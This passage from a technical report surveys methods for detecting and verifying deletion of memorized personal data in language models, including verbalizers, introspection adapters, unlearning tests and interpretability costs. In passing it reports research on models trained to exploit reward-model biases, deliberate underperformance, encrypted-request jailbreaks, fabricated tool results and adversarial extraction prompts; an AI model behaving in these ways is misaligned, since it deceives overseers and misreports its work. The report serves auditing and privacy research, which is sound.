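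The test most relevant to stored content used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and further training taught the model to exploit most of them. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. Auditing agents with the autoencoder could work out why the model behaved oddly without seeing its training data, but they did not find significantly more of the individual preferences. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer often covered particular preferences but never mentioned reward models.

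Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had been trained on the documents. The name of the study may therefore have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activation. This matters less to an inspector who only wants to know whether the inspected model's weights hold the information, because the copy started with the same weights. It does matter for localization, because the description would not show that the activation contained the information.

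The verbalizer's descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. For a text on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. This makes deletion a weak test of any single claim.

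*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that the training objective scores two versions of a claim equally if they lead to the same reconstruction, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the details are correct. If Ada Renner's digits account for 1% of the variation in an activation, a description with the wrong digits can still explain 99% of it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an extreme case by starting an autoencoder from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. The autoencoder reached nearly the normal reconstruction accuracy while 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

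Studies differ on how more training affects false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became better at predicting what a model would do. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This substantially improved accuracy on claims that could be checked against the text, but using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

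Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from these descriptions than from the text itself. The model infers these personal details from the text it is given, so the test doesn't show whether it has stored personal records.

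Bazzani and Mossing ran another test that is closer to the problem of checking generated data. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Descriptions of the activations at the made-up text sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". If a search of the company's model produced a customer code, a similar phrase in the description of the activations at its digits would suggest that the model was inventing the code. The absence of such a phrase would not show that the model had recalled the code. The results also varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of their method.

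### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make a model describe its own behaviour. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model without changing the original ones. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have a known behaviour, then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. The same adapter can be added to a new model fine-tuned from the same base. A further round of training favours accurate reports over invented ones.

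On AuditBench, an auditing agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. The agent could also chat with the model, and any one of its ten guesses could count as a success. Six-digit codes would need a stricter standard, since the agent would have to name the right code and match it to the right person.

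All the behaviours in training and testing were habits or tendencies, such as adding made-up times to answers or playing down fire risks, rather than stored facts about people. Even with behaviours, the adapter tended to report the general effect and miss the particulars. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user encrypts them. For seven of the nine, it revealed at least once that the model would comply, but it never mentioned the cipher. The researchers attribute this to cipher names having appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. An adapter might miss a customer code for the same reason if the code had appeared only in customers' questions.

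The adapter also reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. It correctly reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that were doing this, but it made the same kind of report in 15.8% of its answers about models that weren't. It works less well on anything the model learned before the adapter was trained. When a behaviour was already in the base model, the rate of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another. The adapter would have the same problem with a record from the original training data.

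The company could try to train an adapter for stored data by fine-tuning many copies of a model on different planted letters and rewarding each copy for reciting the codes in its own letters. The adapter might then learn to produce a plausible code for any name, so only its accuracy on codes from new copies would be evidence that it works.

Audit results also depend on how a model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents are easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and that stronger training against confessing makes audits harder. Results from models whose makers did not resist the audit may not hold for models whose makers do resist.

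### Checking a number in a description

Suppose an auditor applies a verbalizer to the activation at the end of "Ada Renner", and the output is "business letter to a customer, code 593072". The theme is right, but the last two digits are in the wrong order. The auditor couldn't know this without the customer list, because a wrong code reads as fluently as the right one. If the description had included her phone number, the verbalizer might have generated the whole number without any basis in stored data.

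An exact match would be much stronger evidence, even from an unreliable tool, as long as the prompt doesn't contain 593027. But repeated attempts make a lucky match more likely, so the result should include the number of attempts. If all the company's codes begin with 59, an inspector who collects 1,000 guesses for Ada Renner has about a 10% chance of getting her code by luck.

The inspector also has to know what data the verbalizer was trained on, because if the company trained it on the same letters, a match gives no evidence about the inspected model. Asking the verbalizer the same questions about the base model's activations, and about other customers' names, can help reveal codes that it produces regardless of the activations it is given.

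Once a description has supplied a candidate code, the inspector can compare it with decoys as usual, without the verbalizer. Inspectors can make this comparison from the start for a record already on their list, so the descriptions are more useful for suggesting records not on the list.

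## Checking whether deleted data has left the weights

Suppose Ada Renner asks the company to delete her data. The company removes her letter from its files and applies an unlearning method to the model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen data, without retraining it from scratch. Before unlearning, the model completed "The customer code of Ada Renner is" with 593027. Now it outputs "I don't know."

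The unlearning method may have removed the code from the weights, or it may only have suppressed it, so that the model no longer outputs the code but the weights still hold it. The difference matters because somebody with the weights may be able to reverse suppression, and further training for an unrelated purpose can sometimes reverse it too.

### What counts as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the answer had been different. Imagine that Ada Renner's code had been 418350, and that the company had trained the model and unlearned her record in the same way. If the final weights would differ only through the randomness of training, they reveal nothing about which code she had. In symbols,

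I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the code, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. For a random six-digit code, it lies between 0 and 19.9 bits. The definition applies only to values that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data, so it suits a random code better than an email address built from a person's name.

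Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, because that would take many training runs with different codes. An inspector can only try to extract the code from the weights. If a fair test succeeds, the weights still held the code, but a failure may mean either that the code is gone or that the test was too weak.

### Why the comparison is a retrained model

How badly a model answers questions about deleted data is an unreliable measure of deletion, because a model that never saw the data will still get some answers partly right. Many unlearning studies use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget a few. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), the model fine-tuned on all 200 gave answers about those few that overlapped with the correct wording by 89% to 93%. A model retrained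 without them still reached about 40%, presumably because many answers repeat words from the question.

A score below the retrained model's does not indicate more thorough deletion. In the same study, the unlearning method SOUL reduced the overlap to 34%, compared with 41% for the retrained model. However, it also reduced the overlap for authors it was supposed to preserve, from 92% to 64%, so much of the apparent forgetting may have been general damage.

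For Ada Renner's code, going too far can even give the code away. Suppose all the company's codes begin with 59, and the inspector ranks the 10,000 possible codes by their probability after her name. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Model | Probability of 593027, given the first two digits | Rank among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 66% | 1 |
| Retrained without her record | 0.01% | 4,120 |
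| Unlearned with method A | 0.3% | 2 |
| Unlearned with method B | 0.0000001% | 10,000 |
| Unlearned with method C | 0.01% | 6,305 |

Method A has suppressed the code but left it thirty times as probable as chance. Method B ranks the code last, which gives it an exposure of zero, but anyone reading the ranking from the bottom would find it on the first guess. Only method C gives a result like the retrained model's.

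Unlearning exists because retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion is impractical. But Ada Renner's letter entered the model during fine-tuning, and the company can repeat that stage from the base model, leaving out the letter and the old invoice with her code. It could then use the retrained model. If it expects many deletion requests, it could instead do this once, with planted codes, to test whether its unlearning method works.

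### Rephrased and translated questions

The simplest check is to ask the network for the deleted data in different ways. If any wording retrieves it, the deletion has failed, but unsuccessful attempts show little because nobody can try every wording.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft applied this check to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on TOFU, then made it forget two authors, each the subject of 20 questions. Another language model wrote eight kinds of adversarial prompt for each question, such as role play, hypothetical framing and claims of authority, and revised the prompts that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

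| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Answers counted as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

NPO and SimNPO train the model to make the true answers less probable, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the unwanted text. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour resembles that of a model trained without the data about the two authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so a high value means only that the test found no clear difference, and with 40 questions it could easily miss one. In a post on Microsoft's research blog, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), the researchers present the study as evidence that information can look forgotten and still be recoverable.

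The gap is probably real, but the percentages are too high to take literally. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten of the answers, and the automatic score was wrong about three. One model described an author's father as an architect and his mother as a journalist, and its answer scored 0.739, although the parents were actually a florist and a game developer. In another case, the model revealed the true answer but scored 0.190, just under the threshold.

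Some correct answers are also easy to guess. The study's main example of a recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Other answers are much harder to guess. For example, one model reproduced, word for word, a sentence about his winning the Prix Goncourt. The study reports no recovery score for a model that had never read about the two authors, so it isn't clear how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% is due to guessing.

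Indirect questions are worth trying too. For five unlearning methods, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered more of the deleted data from most models with questions that required several steps of reasoning than with direct questions. An inspector might ask which customer has the code 593027, or describe Ada Renner by her address instead of her name.

Translation is a separate problem, because a model can forget a fact in one language and keep it in another. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into four other languages. They taught the facts to a Qwen model in one language, unlearned some of them in the same language or a different one, and then asked about them in all five. These are the scores, out of 100, when they asked in the language the model had learned the facts in:

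| Language of the facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 |

An inspector who tested the Russian facts only in English would have seen the score fall from 12 to 2 and might have reported success. If the company wrote to Ada Renner in German but used English sentences to make the model unlearn her code, the important test is whether the model still gives the code when asked in German.

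Gupta and colleagues also translated their questions into seven languages and counted only 2.95% of the answers as leaks. But their model had learned the facts in English, and the Qwen model in the other study, also taught in English, scored only 10 to 15 in the other languages before any unlearning. Low scores in translation may therefore mean that the model could never give the answers in those languages.

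The result of an unlearning test can depend on the script as well as the language. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made a Llama 3 model forget TOFU facts in English. The model then passed the forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. Failing shows that the model behaved differently from one that had never learned the facts, but doesn't show that it gave the right answers. The result comes mainly from one unlearning method. Still, it supports their argument that passing a fixed set of questions is weak evidence that the data is inaccessible in other ways. They add that no such test can certify deletion.

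### The probability of an answer the model doesn't give

Measuring the probability the model assigns to 593027 is a stronger check than seeing whether the model outputs it, because a model can stop giving an answer long before the answer's probability falls to chance.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how large the difference can be for personal data. An unlearned model produced nonsense when asked for people's postcodes, so it received a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers then recovered 97% of the postcodes by considering only the scores of tokens relevant to a postcode. Ranking 593027 against other six-digit codes is the same kind of test.

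Anthropic researchers found a similar gap in models that had unlearned knowledge about hacking. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing, when they had to choose among the letters A to D. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right one the highest probability for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also warns that multiple-choice scores can obscure how an unlearned model responds in free text.

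Forgetting that nobody intended can leave the same kind of trace. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cold. When the training repeated each fact in just two formats, the finished model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. For each fact, the researchers tracked the log probability L of a sentence stating it:

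share of the gain kept = (L now − L originally) / (L just after learning − L originally)

The experiment was repeated three times, and in 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact. The median share kept in these cases was 69%.

If fine-tuning raised the probability of Ada Renner's code from one in a million to 53%, and the model kept 69% of that gain in log probability, the code would still have a probability of about 0.9%. A user who asked once would almost certainly not see it, but it would be roughly 9,000 times as probable as chance. The 69% figure doesn't carry over directly to deletion, because later training, rather than an unlearning method, caused the forgetting in this study. The gain may also include the general wording of the sentence, so the inspector should measure only the probability of the code's digits and compare it with that of decoys.

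### Middle layers

A model may compute the code in its middle layers and then discard it before the output. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token scores, can sometimes detect it there. In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal used model editing to delete single facts and then looked for such traces. In a substantial share of cases, the deleted answer was still in a limited list of candidates taken from the model's internals. Such a list is weak evidence for a single digit, so the inspector again needs decoys and other customers' names for comparison.

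Xiang and colleagues offer one explanation of why such traces survive. In their models, unlearning left the representations that languages share largely intact in the early and middle layers and mostly changed the later ones. They also computed an average direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations. Reversing this shift while the model answered recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. A single direction can hardly contain the answers to dozens of questions, so the answers must have come mostly from the weights.

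This reasoning fails for a single record. A direction computed from Ada Renner's own sentence could encode her digits, because one of the two models compared still stored them. The inspector should compute the direction from other deleted records and then test it on hers.

An empty reading from the middle layers doesn't show that the code is gone, because some unlearning methods disturb the computation much earlier. 凤凰网 reports that in the Anthropic study, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR seemed to let the right answer form partway through the network and then suppress it near the output. With other methods, text about hacking set off a disturbance that scrambled the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful in ordinary tests were in this second group. If Ada Renner's name set off such a disturbance, the model might never compute her code. The logit lens would then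 show nothing at any layer, even though undoing the disturbance could bring the code back.

In several of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some suppressed answers to first place. This search also needs a control that restores the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Copying back the old weights could also put the record back into the model rather than show that it was still there. A recovery is therefore better evidence if the inspector chooses the neurons using other people's records.

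### Probes on the changed model

A trained probe can detect traces that the logit lens can't decode. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested language models for programming that had unlearned outdated ways of using software libraries. Probes on the models' layers could still distinguish outdated from current usage. This suggests that the knowledge survived, but a probe might also separate the two by function names alone. Repeating the test on a model that had never learned the outdated usage would show how much of the result the names explain.

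To check for Ada Renner's code, the inspector could train a new probe on other deleted records to tell true codes from decoys. A probe trained before unlearning may fail even if the information is still there, because unlearning shifts the activations. If the new probe separates her true code from decoys in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, the deletion was incomplete.

A negative probe result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Probes read activations, so they can't find information that is stored in the weights but doesn't appear in those activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes have low accuracy on models after unlearning with RMU, although suitable prompts can still extract the information from them.

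### Retraining on related facts

Their own test tries to undo whatever keeps the information hidden. They call it retraining on T, or RTT, where T is the set of facts used for retraining:

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone to guess one another, and unlearn all of them.
2. Divide the facts at random into five parts.
3. Train the unlearned model again on four of the parts.
4. Test it on the fifth, which the retraining never mentions.

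If the facts in the fifth part come back, the model can't have learned them from the retraining, so its weights must still have held them. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, mostly with a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The facts included general knowledge, hazardous knowledge and the years of historical events. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training against the true answers, and training on wrong answers. They adjusted each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep.

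For facts from the model's original training, RTT restored at least 88% of the earlier accuracy with every method. That figure overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple-choice, and with four options a model that knows nothing scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, an 88% recovery would mean a score of 61.6%, which is about 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. The recovery is still strong evidence that these methods mostly hid the facts rather than removing them.

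The results also suggest that facts from a later round of fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning. The researchers tested this with random birth years for invented names. Unlearning may therefore work better on Ada Renner's letter, which the company added by fine-tuning, than on personal data from the original web text. For the same reason, studies based on TOFU may make unlearning look more robust than it is for web data.

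If the company had to delete 500 random customer codes, it could run the test by making the model unlearn all of them, retraining it on 400 and asking it for the other 100, including Ada Renner's. A model that had lost the codes would probably get none of the 100 right. If it got 60 right, the unlearning had mostly hidden them rather than removed them. The company should also give the same retraining to a model that never saw any of the 500. If that model does well too, the codes follow a pattern, such as the order of registration, and the test is measuring how well a model can guess them.

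A deletion request from one person provides no related facts to retrain on. The company would have to delete some planted codes along with her data, using the same method, and then retrain on those codes.

An older test trains the model on the deleted facts themselves and counts the steps it needs to relearn them. Fast relearning suggests some information remained, but Deeb and Roger point out that there is usually no reliable baseline for what counts as fast. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow further training, which would look like removal in this test.

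RTT is the strongest of these checks because it can reverse several kinds of hiding at once, including kinds the inspector hasn't thought of. If the information doesn't return, the weights probably hold little of it, at least in a form that this amount of training can recover. In the LACUNA experiment, for example, a similar attack failed to recover some phone numbers even though the unlearning methods had mostly changed the wrong weights.

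### When a recovery score overstates what came back

Accuracy can rise after one of these tests without any deleted data returning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of four models and found that accuracy often recovered most for the methods that had looked best beforehand. On one model, two methods had reduced accuracy almost to chance, and retraining raised it by 27 to 28 percentage points. In one exception, however, retraining partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken, rather than restoring the targeted knowledge.

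The same problem appeared in another experiment, on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning one version on school mathematics raised its accuracy on hazardous biology from 26% to 54%. Its accuracy on general knowledge rose about as much, from 25% to 55%, so the model had probably become better at answering questions in general.

The accuracy scores also overstated how much knowledge was recovered. For two other versions, removing a direction from the activations raised accuracy on the biology questions from 28% to 54% and from 34% to 58%. The experimenter had the models explain a sample of the answers that had changed from wrong to right, and only 40% and 47% of the explanations supported the answer. The others contradicted it, made no sense or were unrelated to it. However, even for answers that had been right all along, only 63% and 60% of the explanations were sound. Much of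 the incoherence therefore came from the damage done by unlearning, and some of the recovery was real.

A six-digit code is less open to this error than a multiple-choice question, because a model is very unlikely to write 593027 after Ada Renner's name by luck. The greater risk is that the test itself gives the model the code. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that a test should give the model as little information as possible. If the retraining data includes the invoice that reads "Renner, A. (593027)", the model will learn the code again whether or not the deletion worked. A prompt that contains the first four digits leaves only a hundred possible codes. An automated search that keeps revising its prompts until the model answers correctly will sometimes stop at a lucky guess.

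To catch such errors, the inspector should run each check on three models: the original, the unlearned model and a model retrained without the deleted data. Suppose a check finds 90 of 100 deleted codes in the first model, 35 in the second and none in the third. The first result shows that the check can detect stored codes, and the third shows that it doesn't supply them itself, so at least 35 codes are still in the unlearned weights. If the check had found only 5 in the first model, finding none in the second would be almost no evidence that the deletion worked.

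## What changes when the model is large

Most experiments on finding, tracing and deleting stored records have used language models with 9 billion weights or fewer. Some publicly downloadable models now have about a hundred times as many. A larger model usually retains more of its training text, and the inspector has more weights and activations to search.

### How memorization grows with size

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, the share of personal data that the Pythia models reproduced exactly rose from 2.7% at 160 million weights to 13.6% at 6.9 billion. The growth depends on the type of data:

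| Weights | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Nearly all the growth comes from email and IP addresses, and some of it may come from better guessing based on names in the prompt. The phone number percentages are based on only 61 numbers without the country code and 81 with it, so the largest model reproduced six in total and the smallest two. Those counts are too small to show whether memorization of phone numbers grows with model size. This matters for Ada Renner's customer code, which is more like a phone number than an email address.

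In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families, the largest with 32 billion weights. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Within a family, the success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Between families, it differed by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, completed nearly 10% of the samples, while the first generation of OLMo models had the lowest rate. An inspector therefore can't predict from size alone how much a model has memorized.

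Larger models also memorized more ordinary prose. In Pythia, it made up 5.5% of the memorized sequences at 1 billion weights and 8.6% at 12 billion, which makes business letters a somewhat more likely target. Larger models generally needed less of the original text as a prompt, although this trend stalled between 7 and 13 billion weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found that larger Pythia models forget less during training, but its results contradict an earlier finding that they also memorize faster. According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, researchers still don't know why larger models memorize more.

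### Capacity in bits per weight

Another approach is to measure the most a model can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. For N strings,

bits memorized = 704 × N − Σ log₂(1 / P(string))

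where P is the probability the trained model gives each string. If the model gives a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it has memorized 604 of the 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A random six-digit code like Ada Renner's contains 19.9 bits, which would use the capacity of between five and six weights. If the model stored nothing but such codes, it would have room for about 1.4 billion of them. The training text for such a model can take up 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity, although compression would shrink the text considerably.

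This conversion extrapolates by a factor of 400, from random-string models with at most 20 million weights to a model with 8 billion. Other experiments give different figures for capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates 2 bits per weight for synthetic facts that the model saw 1,000 times each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight with random labels. At that rate, 8 billion weights would have room for about 320 million codes. The conversion also doesn't account for the capacity a model needs to link each code to the right name, or for the large share it uses for grammar and general knowledge.

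When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, their models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they learned general patterns instead and retained less of each passage. Models trained on the largest text collections, which the researchers had deduplicated, completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. The researchers' formula predicts that a membership test based on the loss will do no better than chance on the average text once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, as current models have.

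These results describe average text, not random codes, and real training collections contain duplicates. A capacity estimate can't rule out that a model has stored an individual record, since 20 bits would fit in even the smallest of these models.

Capacity matters more when the inspector examines a compressed copy. People often store the weights of large models at lower precision so that they fit on fewer machines. For example, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites NVIDIA's published 4-bit versions of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. In the experiments in *Physics of Language Models*, storing weights as 8-bit integers did not reduce capacity, but storing them as 4-bit integers reduced it from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. Newer 4-bit formats may lose less. Even if the inspector finds no trace of Ada Renner's code in a 4-bit copy, though,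 the full-precision model may still contain one.

Even without compression, small numerical differences can change the result of an exact-match test. *Don't Forget!* could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as memorized by the same models, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Most of these sequences differed by only a few tokens. This is another reason to measure the code's probability instead of testing for an exact match.

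### False alarms in a long search

A probe that is accurate on a balanced test can be almost useless when recalled text is rare. Suppose an inspector runs a probe over a billion tokens, of which the model recalls 10,000. The probe misclassifies 0.1% of recalled tokens and 0.1% of the rest, which is the error rate of Slonski's best probes. It would correctly flag 9,990 tokens and wrongly flag about a million, so the model recalls only about 1% of the flagged tokens.

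| Test | Recalled tokens flagged | Other tokens flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probe alone | 9,990 | 999,990 | 1.0% |
| Followed by an independent test with the same error rate | 9,980 | 1,000 | 90.9% |
| Followed by a test that repeats a tenth of the probe's false alarms | 9,980 | 99,999 | 9.1% |

The second test runs only on the tokens the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it removes 99.9% of the false alarms and loses only ten recalled tokens. But two probes trained on the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors. Both might flag Ada Renner's code because the letter around it is a memorized template. Comparing her code with decoys is a better second test because the template is the same for both.

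The inspector can also narrow the search beforehand by matching patterns such as email addresses. If this leaves a million of the billion tokens, including 5,000 of the recalled ones, the probe would flag 4,995 recalled tokens and 995 others, a precision of 83%. But the search would miss the other half of the recalled text. It could easily miss a customer code, for example, because the code looks like any other six-digit number.

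Pattern matching also causes false alarms. The detectors in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* flagged about 1.28 million strings as phone numbers without a country code in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that only about 278,000 were real. One flagged string was 2147483647, a computing constant that begins with a Dallas area code.

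Newer training collections are much larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. A probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens would produce about 17 billion false alarms on that much text.

### Superposition

Even when a search finds the right text, isolating the record inside the network is difficult because many features may share the same neurons, which is called superposition. The idea is that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activations rather than as a single neuron, and can fit in more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap.

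For example, two neurons can represent three features with these directions:

- Feature A: (1, 0)
- Feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is active, the activations are (1, 0). Taking their dot product with each direction gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A function that replaces negative values with zero removes this interference, leaving only A's value. If A and B are active together, each gives about 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

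Suppose feature A represented Ada Renner's code. The first neuron would rank highest in a trace, and switching it off would remove A. It would also reduce B and C to about three-quarters of their strength, because they use the same neuron. In a real network, a neuron may contribute to very many features, so switching it off can affect many unrelated records.

SAEs try to separate these directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The widest ones for the 9-billion-weight model split activations of 3,584 numbers into about a million features. Training minimized

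(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (number of active features)

averaged over 4 to 16 billion tokens of general text. A feature that was active only for Ada Renner would hardly change this average, even if her letter were in the sample. A million features may therefore include one for business letters or numbers in general, but probably none for her code.

One feature can also be spread over several layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason separate SAEs for each layer can present an incomplete picture. But some features may be simpler. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features found by transcoders, which approximate an MLP's computation using a few active features at a time, are "neurons in disguise".

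### The cost of covering every layer

Gemma Scope shows how much work it takes to train SAEs for a whole model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, which cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models but only three layers of the 27-billion-weight model. Training used more than 20% of the compute for GPT-3 and, according to Google DeepMind (2024), about 15% of the compute for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers also stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

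Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. It reports about 110 petabytes of storage and a total of more than a trillion weights in the new tools, far more than in the models they describe.

Tools that connect layers are harder still to scale. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature found in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A model with L layers therefore needs L(L + 1)/2 connections, which is 351 for 26 layers and 1,830 for 60. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation with specialised software, but the number of weights in the transcoder still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained these transcoders only for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion weights. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one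 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights in 17.6 hours on eight GPUs. It explained about 75% of the variation in the outputs it was trained to reproduce.

| Tool | Model | Layers | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT-Forge) | Llama 3.2 1B | All | 141 GPU-hours |
| Five transcoders (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) | Gemma 3 4B | All | About 140 GPU-hours |
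| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, up to 27B | All up to 9B, three at 27B | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, up to 27B | All | About 110 petabytes of storage |
| SAE by the company Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 1,000B | One | 480 GPU-hours to collect the activations |

The last row comes from Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Goodfire adapted software built for fast text generation and collected activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. That is 480 GPU-hours, not including training the SAE. The compressed activations from one layer took up about 33 terabytes, so sixty layers would take up about 2 petabytes.

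An inspector who already has Ada Renner's record can avoid most of this computation. Measuring the code's probability and patching layers require only ordinary runs of the model. Gradient methods are harder to scale because they need extra memory, and software built for fast generation usually doesn't compute gradients. The amount of computation is therefore a bigger obstacle to searching for unknown records than to testing a known one.

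McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs for chat models by starting from the SAEs for the original models, since most features carry over. The company may also be able to do this for its fine-tuned model, but the existing SAE could not have learned a feature for Ada Renner's letter, which entered during fine-tuning.

### What researchers have tried on the largest models

| Study or model | Weights |
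|---|---|
| **Inspection studies** | |
| Stoehr and colleagues, weight gradients | 0.125 billion |
| Slonski, probes for memorized text | 1 billion |
| Chang and colleagues, deletion test | Up to 6.9 billion |
| Boglioni and colleagues, planted personal data | 1 and 7 billion |
| Merullo and colleagues, loss curvature | 7 billion |
| Dong and colleagues, privacy neurons across languages | 3 to 8 billion |
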